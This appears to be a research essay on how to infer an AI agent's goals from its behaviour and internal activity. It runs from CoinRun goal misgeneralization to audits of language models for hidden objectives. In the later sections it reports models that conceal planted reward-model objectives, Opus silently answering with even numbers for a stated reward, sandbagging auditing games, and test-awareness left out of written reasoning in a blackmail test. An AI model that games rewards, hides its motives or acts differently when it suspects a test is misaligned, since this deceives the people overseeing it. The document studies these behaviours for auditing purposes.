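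An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's goal. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the value of that state. One environment can test all the states at once, and ten rounds narrow each value to about a thousandth of the range between worst and best.

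Experimenters who can only move walls also learn much more from several mazes than from one. In simulations where the highest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square where it was least accurate.

All of this assumes an optimal agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a related result for agents that give up some reward to act more randomly. An observer can recover such an agent's reward function by watching it act in two sufficiently different environments, but must know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

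### A weak player or a player who wants to lose

Suppose a chess player loses 90 games out of 100. One observer believes the player is an expert, who would lose 5% of games when trying to win and 95% when trying to lose. For this observer, each defeat is 19 times as likely if the player is trying to lose rather than win, so the player is almost certainly trying to lose. Another observer believes the player is a beginner who faces strong opponents, and concludes that the player is trying to win and failing.

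The observers could settle the argument by looking at the moves only if they assumed the player knows that losing the queen is bad. In that case, a player who wanted to lose would presumably give the queen away, while a beginner would try to protect it. But a player who wanted to lose and thought that good moves were bad and bad moves were good would make the same moves as the beginner.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Their paper is about human preferences, but the proof applies to any policy. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). Any reward function is compatible with that policy, because the planner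 could output π whatever the reward is.

Such planners seem contrived, so one might hope to rule them out by choosing the simplest account of the agent. The table applies the argument to the chess player and lists five accounts, all of which fit every move.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With a beginner's habits |
| To lose | With the same habits in reverse |
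| Nothing | By a fixed rule that takes no account of what it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly those moves | As badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every account has to generate the player's policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The last three accounts are only slightly longer than the policy, so they are about as short as possible. The accounts of winning and losing differ only by two sign changes, so they are nearly equal in length. Choosing the simplest account would therefore favour the three useless ones and could not distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of losing.

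The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a human player is longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify which mistakes the player makes and how often.

Watching the player in more positions doesn't help, because each account fits what the player would do in all of them. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must share many of these assumptions, but not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

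### The agent that ran past the coin

Knowing how an agent was trained can supply some of the missing assumptions. If a chess program was rewarded only for winning, it is unlikely to want to lose and also to mistake winning moves for losing ones. But *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its training rewards.

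In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The trained agent reached it reliably, and most people watching would have said it wanted the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

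Watching more of the original levels would not have revealed this, because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves in all of them. The reward function would not have revealed it either, since both goals earned the full reward.

"Go right" was also only a guess. The agent might have been heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "go right". However, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

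The agent's actor, which determined its actions, and its critic, which estimated future reward, suggested different goals. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. Someone inferring the goal from the critic would have concluded that it was to reach the wall, but the agent did not stop there.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not distinguished the two.

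More varied training reduced the problem. Agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with coins at the right end and then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere. It learnt to pursue the coin without any reward information on the new levels.

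### Wanting an outcome and being able to reach it

In CoinRun, two goals could explain the same moves. An observer who considers only one goal can also mistake an easy outcome for a desired one. Montese raises this objection to intention values, the probabilities that an agent will fulfil a goal from a given state. An intention value combines the probability that the agent chooses an action, P(a | s), with the probability that the action leads to a particular next state, P(s′ | a, s). A high value may therefore mean that the agent wants the outcome, that the outcome is easy to reach, or both.

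Montese's answer, which is still in progress, is the *potential intention*, the highest intention value the agent could have in a state if it could choose every action until the goal was fulfilled. Comparing this with the agent's actual intention value shows how much of its opportunity the agent uses.

Suppose three cooks each make one choice between a helpful action and an unhelpful one. The numbers are invented.

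| Cook | Chance of delivery after the helpful action | Chance after the unhelpful action | How often the cook chooses the helpful action | Intention value | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, but the partner often blocks the way | 0.5 | 0 | Always | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has a clear path and rarely uses it | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, but delivery is easy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

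The coin-tossing cook has the highest intention value. Dividing each cook's intention value by its potential intention gives 1 for the keen cook and 0.2 for the cook that ignores its clear path, so this ratio separates a blocked agent from an unwilling one. But the coin-tossing cook's ratio is 0.89, so it still looks keen.

To tell that the cook is tossing a coin, an observer also needs the lowest value that the cook's choices could produce. The intention quotient from 2023 includes this minimum. Here the quotient is (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5, as expected from a coin toss. Potential intention is therefore better at explaining why a value is low than why it is high.

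A policy graph contains only actions that the agent took. A cook that had a clear path but never took the helpful action would therefore have a potential intention of 0, and would seem unable to deliver rather than unwilling.

Montese also wants to use potential intention for agents with several goals, such as the self-driving car that stopped when another vehicle cut in. She interprets the stop as prioritising safety over the lane change. She plans to map which goals help, hinder or have no effect on one another.

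An agent's priorities show in its behaviour only when its goals conflict, and even then a single choice reveals little. Suppose braking gives the car a 0.99 chance of avoiding a collision and a 0.20 chance of completing the lane change, while driving on gives 0.70 and 0.80. If the car puts weight w on safety and 1 − w on changing lanes, it should brake whenever

0.29w > 0.60(1 − w),

which means whenever w is above about 0.67. Braking here fits a car that gives safety a weight of 0.7 as well as one that gives it 0.999. To tell them apart, an observer would have to see how they respond to much smaller risks.

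### What the agent expected to happen

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, try to explain an action by the outcome the agent expects from it. They study agents that learn a number Q(s, a), the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s, and usually pick the action with the highest number. They prove that if an environment has several optimal policies, nobody can in general recover the expected outcome from these numbers after training.

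Their proof uses a small example. From the starting state, the agent can go up or down. Either way, it then chooses between a final reward of 2 and one of 1. An agent that plays well gets 2 by either route, so the value of the starting state is 2. We can't tell from that value which route the agent expects to take.

The proof covers agents that learn values, environments with tied optimal policies, and investigators who look only at the value estimates. An investigator with more information can often do better. For example, one who knows all the Q-values and where each action leads can work out that the agent will choose the reward of 2 after going up. Watching the agent would also show which way it goes.

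Yau and colleagues would object that watching or simulating an agent shows what happens, which can differ from what the agent learnt to expect. They trained an agent to play blackjack using a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped too early. Simulating its future games would not have shown this false expectation.

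Yau and colleagues solve this by recording the agent's expectations during training. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it also updates a "belief map" of how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value if the program stores the Q-values and the belief map in tables that start at zero. This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, although they found that the method worked well in their experiments with them.

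A belief map doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished agent without one. An expected outcome also may not be a goal. The blackjack player expected to go bust if it took a card, so it stopped to avoid that.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Auditors often want to know an agent's goal so that they can predict what it will do, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that knowing the goal may not be enough. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its internal world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people observed it.

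In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments with the goal of making patients healthy. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, which affects the disease.

Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data equally well. By their equations, under the first model treatment B would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment A for 20%, while under the second B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The AI may have learnt either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

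The data still narrow the possible range of the advantage that the AI sees in B over A. It must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The range widens if the AI has learnt a substitute for the intended goal. If its own idea of health agrees with the doctors' in at least 90% of the cases they call healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two ideas are related, the range is again −1 to 1.

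The example is deliberately unfavourable, and in other cases an observer can rule out some decisions. Seeing the agent in more environments helps by excluding some of the models it could have learnt. But if the agent knows that some mechanism has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether an AI considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have fared the same.

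Programs that infer goals from behaviour also make many mistakes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four models identified the right goal 36% of the time when given half of an agent's path and 56% when given all of it. The results were similar for agents not included in its training. A better model might make fewer mistakes, so these figures don't show how much of the error is due to paths that fit several goals.

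### Evidence from inside the agent

If an agent's behaviour is consistent with several goals, researchers with access to the agent can examine its internal workings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of an entire grid and instructed it to move through the grid to a goal square.

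A wrong turn could mean that the model wasn't trying to reach the square or that it had represented the map incorrectly. To distinguish these, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have made many of its mistakes while pursuing the right goal with a faulty internal map.

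Some of these matches must be accidental, since there are only four moves and often more than one is right. Across grid sizes, the model's moves also matched the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%).

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. The researchers tested whether the model uses it by replacing the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in a single layer at the positions they had used for the probe had no effect.

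In the behavioural tests, the model also seemed to have a second goal of collecting keys. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal square. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt from its training data that keys help players progress in games.

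Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable.

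That is a strong conclusion to draw from the failure of a few classifiers. The classifiers also had only the raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined the network's activity during the task. Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection that is harder to answer with better probes. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow and always find cheese. We could reasonably say that the mouse was searching for cheese, even if nothing in its brain distinguished cheese from other yellow things.

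### Is there a fact about an agent's goal?

One response to these problems is to treat a goal as just the description that best predicts an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on this idea. When nobody has proposed a goal, they search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts what the agent does.

If the class includes goals such as "make exactly the moves this agent makes", every agent that acts consistently gets the highest possible score. Whoever chooses the class has to exclude such goals in advance, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

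*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of goal-directedness that allows for a lack of skill. An agent scores 0 if it performs no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its abilities permit. Suppose random moves would win two games in 100 against strong opponents, and a beginner playing as well as they can would win ten. A beginner who wins ten scores 1 despite losing 90, and one who wins six scores (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. But researchers have to measure the player's abilities in separate tests, and a player who deliberately does badly in those as well will seem weak rather than unwilling.

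Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and each possibility can be divided further. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. If there are two mice, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard think that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits an agent, rather than a property of the agent. They would rather run agents in realistic simulations and study their behaviour without first deciding what the agents want.

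Even if they are right, a guess about an agent's goal can be wrong. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predicted the same moves until the researchers moved the coin. After that, the first description predicted the wrong moves. This test didn't require finding a goal inside the agent. If two descriptions predicted the same behaviour in every situation that could arise, an auditor would have no practical reason to choose between them.

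It is difficult to choose between two descriptions of an agent's goal when they have predicted its behaviour equally well so far but disagree about untested situations that could arise. A claim about the goal is therefore safer if it specifies the conditions it was tested under. The training levels supported the claim that the CoinRun agent reaches coins at the right end of a level, but not the broader claim that it wants coins.

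People who believe that a goal is a real state inside the agent can say that one of the two descriptions was true. They would then have to say where the CoinRun agent's goal was located, since its critic assigned a high value to the wall but its actor ran through it.

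## Can explanations of language-model agents be judged by their goals?

A language-model agent uses a language model to read text and choose actions, such as running code or sending messages. People usually give it its task in words, whereas nobody told the CoinRun agent what to do. The model's developer often publishes a description of how the model should behave, and many agents write out their reasoning before they act. An observer therefore starts with several candidate goals instead of none, but these goals may conflict, and the agent may not be pursuing any of them.

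### A request for an odd number

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a small test of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. A user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation, contains a line of code stating that even numbers earn a reward. Opus always gives an odd number without the system prompt, but with it nearly always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward.

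42 is almost certainly not a slip, because these apparent slips appear only with the reward line. Someone who took the user's instruction as the model's goal would still call it one. Reading the model's own words wouldn't correct that mistake, because the model doesn't mention any other goal.

One alternative explanation is that Opus wanted the reward. It may also have read the line as a hint about what the operator wanted, and put the operator's wishes above the user's, or it may have been trying to pass a test. The researchers used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into text, which mentioned the reward, a suspicion that this was a test, and both odd and even answers.

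The researchers then altered that internal activity to represent a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random alteration, so the line's content about even numbers influenced its choice. But Opus could have been obeying the operator rather than pursuing the reward, since an operator who penalises even numbers presumably doesn't want them. A better test might add a sentence in which the operator asks for odd numbers despite the reward. A model pursuing the reward should still answer with even numbers.

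### A hidden motive and four teams

Researchers can get a known answer by training a model to have an objective and then asking investigators to find it, as Marks and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it can have faults, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate.

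Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learnt from a large body of text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 faults supposedly shared by all reward models. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. The finished model put chocolate into recipes, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. An investigator could invent a separate purpose for each habit, but only the planted objective explains them all.

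Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes depended on searching the model's training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford study. Outside auditors seldom have that data.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learnt the answer can't play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had the same problem in a game about models that deliberately perform below their ability. With ten models and one investigating team, its researchers could not calculate detection rates. They also warn that a technique's success for somebody who already knows which models are sandbagging is not strong evidence that it would have worked for somebody who didn't. The same caution applies to explanations,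 which are much easier to find convincing once you know the goal.

### Programs as investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat an investigation as often as needed. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of several copies of another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the copies learnt their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

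The investigator questions a model at length and submits ten guesses. Another language model then checks whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | What it does | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
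| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | The investigator reads what happened in 50 earlier tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts. Without it, text completion, user sampling and prefilling were no better than conversation alone. How a model was trained mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

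Investigators sometimes had the right evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. One model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators took this for flattery even though the test summaries described it directly. Other people's hypotheses could also mislead them. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who relied on conversation alone. In half of the investigations with summaries, they used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise.

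The success rates only roughly measure how often investigators identify a goal. An investigator gets ten guesses, which leaves plenty of room for error, and many of the right answers are habits rather than goals. "Secretly wants user to become attached" is a goal, but "gets more enthusiastic" is a habit, which an investigator can describe correctly without explaining why the agent does it.

### Goals that nobody planted

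Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests this. An auditor read a model's answers and the prompt behind them, with no list of candidate quirks, and either described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that there was none.

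For an ordinary Llama 70B with no planted quirk, the auditor correctly answered "none" only 8% of the time after reading 50 answers. It typically reported that the model was trying to maximise user engagement. This was partly because the prompt told the model not to deny having goals. With two other prompts, the auditor still invented a quirk about half the time, answering "none" in 49% and 53% of cases.

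The researchers describe the main invented goal as vague, harmless-sounding and plausible for most models. It is easy to fulfil by accident, like "move up, wherever you are" in Overcooked, because nearly any helpful answer might keep a user engaged.

False alarms matter most when hidden goals are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden goal. An investigator with AuditBench's best success rate, 58%, would find about six of them. If the same investigator invented a goal for 47% of the other 90 models, that would add about 42 false alarms. The two rates come from different investigators and different tests, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a benchmark for explanations should include models without hidden goals and accept "no goal" as an answer.

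### How good is a planted answer?

Researchers choose a planted objective before anyone explains the behaviour, as they did with the rewards in Ms. Pacman. The objective is therefore a better standard for judging explanations than an observer's guess, which can contain the same errors as the explanation.

Researchers can also plant a behavior that few people would think of. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Investigators rarely discovered this through conversation alone. With user sampling and a helper, they found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigators to compare how it treated employees of different companies. An observer with a record of ordinary conversations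 might never see the difference, and a policy graph could not represent it if its simplified states left out the user's employer.

The answer key is correct only if training instilled the intended goal, as with the game-playing agents that learnt their goals from rewards. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their models showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. This confirms the behaviour but not a motive behind it, since a model trained on flattering conversations may flatter people without pursuing any goal in doing so.

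Goals that arise unplanned may also be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through short, narrow training, and they cite research showing that this changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed gradually over many kinds of task might leave fainter traces. The original Llama also had quirks of its own, so an investigator could report one of these correctly and be marked wrong.

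An unplanned failure may not involve a goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduces one of its studies with the question of whether failing AI systems will systematically pursue unintended goals or take nonsensical actions that further no goal. Success at finding planted objectives is weak evidence of how well an investigator would recognise the second kind of failure, in which every goal-based explanation is false.

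### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence because it can suggest goals that an observer would not have considered. But the reasoning may not be what produced the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem for which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, and then gave 48. Someone reading the calculations would have predicted 24. The researchers had suspected that the model had memorised the wrong answer from faulty training data.

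Written reasoning can also omit something that would change how we explain the behaviour. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. The possibility of a test never appeared in its written reasoning, but it did appear in text produced from its internal activity. "It refused because blackmail is wrong" and "it refused because this looked like a test" predict the same behaviour in this run but might predict different behaviour in a real office.

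Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of this research, reports figures for other tests. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, the translated activity showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although the model never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations.

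The researchers counted a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen pieces of the response showed suspicion of a test, so the percentages depend on how many pieces they chose and don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. When the researchers rewrote eleven sets of test questions to look more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every set, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

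The translated activity also does not always reveal more than the model's words. Across the whole blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected suspicion. The tool sampled only 50 pieces of responses that were thousands of pieces long, and even pieces right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model needs fewer written steps to reach a decision, the steps it writes may contain less of what determined the decision.

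### Turning internal activity into text

The tool in these studies, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models. As the model under study reads or writes a piece of text, one of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The first language model turns these numbers into a few short paragraphs. The second receives only the paragraphs and tries to recover the numbers. Training improves both models by rewarding accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

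1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original list, ĥ the recovered one, h̄ the average list, and E an average over many examples. The score is 0 if the second model does no better than always answering with the average, and 1 if recovery is perfect. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the paragraphs to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. A false detail like this can still help recovery because it points to the right subject. The researchers found that general themes were more often correct than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several points in the text. They could establish this only for claims about the passage, which anyone can check against the text. A goal-based explanation depends on claims about what the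 model is thinking or trying to do, which can't be checked this way.

The researchers therefore look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translated activity referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An observer looking for a purpose might have accepted that the model switched to Russian to help a Russian speaker, but that explanation would not have led anyone to repair the data.

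They also had language-model investigators use the tool to examine the model with the invented Oxford study. Without access to the training data, investigators with the tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

An investigator won, or "found the motivation", by establishing that the model knew its odd habits matched documented faults in reward models, for example by naming the Oxford study. That is evidence about what the model knows, but the model could know that chocolate scores well without adding it for that reason. The part of the tool that writes the paragraphs also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have mentioned reward models because it had learnt about them in the same training, rather than because they influenced a particular answer.

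Other tools let an investigator ask questions. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity. This is convenient for testing a guessed goal, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built question-answering tools, rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by ten per cent, and the tools sometimes produced confident answers that were made up. The researchers consider an unprompted mention of a goal better evidence than agreement with a question about it.

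Explanations from simpler tools have less room for invented content. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer, using a fixed calculation instead of a second language model. It recovers intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. But the list doesn't show which concepts are goals. "Reward" could appear on it because the model wants a reward or merely because it has read the word.

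According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For the same reason, a translation can suggest that an agent has a goal or cast doubt on it, but it can't be the standard for judging explanations.

### Montese's doubt

Montese asks whether goal-based explanations can be reliable for agents that contain language models. She argues that such models learn to predict the next word rather than to understand what language means, and that this weakens the causal connection between a model's input and its output. Goal-based explanations depend on that connection. For example, "It sent the email in order to warn the customer" is false if the goal of warning the customer played no part in producing the email. She leaves open whether reliable explanations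 are always possible.

One reply is that the task a system trains on doesn't determine what it learns. An agent trained to collect coins learnt to run to the right, and a model trained to predict words might learn to plan. The best evidence for this comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The translation of the model's activity at the end of that line already included "rabbit", the word that would end the next line.

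The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In this case, a word the model had not yet written causally influenced the line leading up to it. The explanation "it wrote the line this way in order to end on 'rabbit'" therefore has experimental support, even though the model learnt by predicting words.

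The support is limited. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the altered model broke the rhyme when it wrote toward its new word. The experiment is better evidence that the model had the narrow purpose of reaching a particular word than that it had the broader purpose of writing a rhyme, which is what the user had asked for.

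Montese's doubt is harder to answer when behaviour is unstable. Whether Opus gave an odd or an even number depended on small details of the prompt and on tiny numerical differences in how the computer ran the network. The researchers could not reproduce the effect reliably through Anthropic's public service. A goal can explain why a model's answer changes with the stated reward, but not why it changes when the prompt, the reward and the goal all stay the same.
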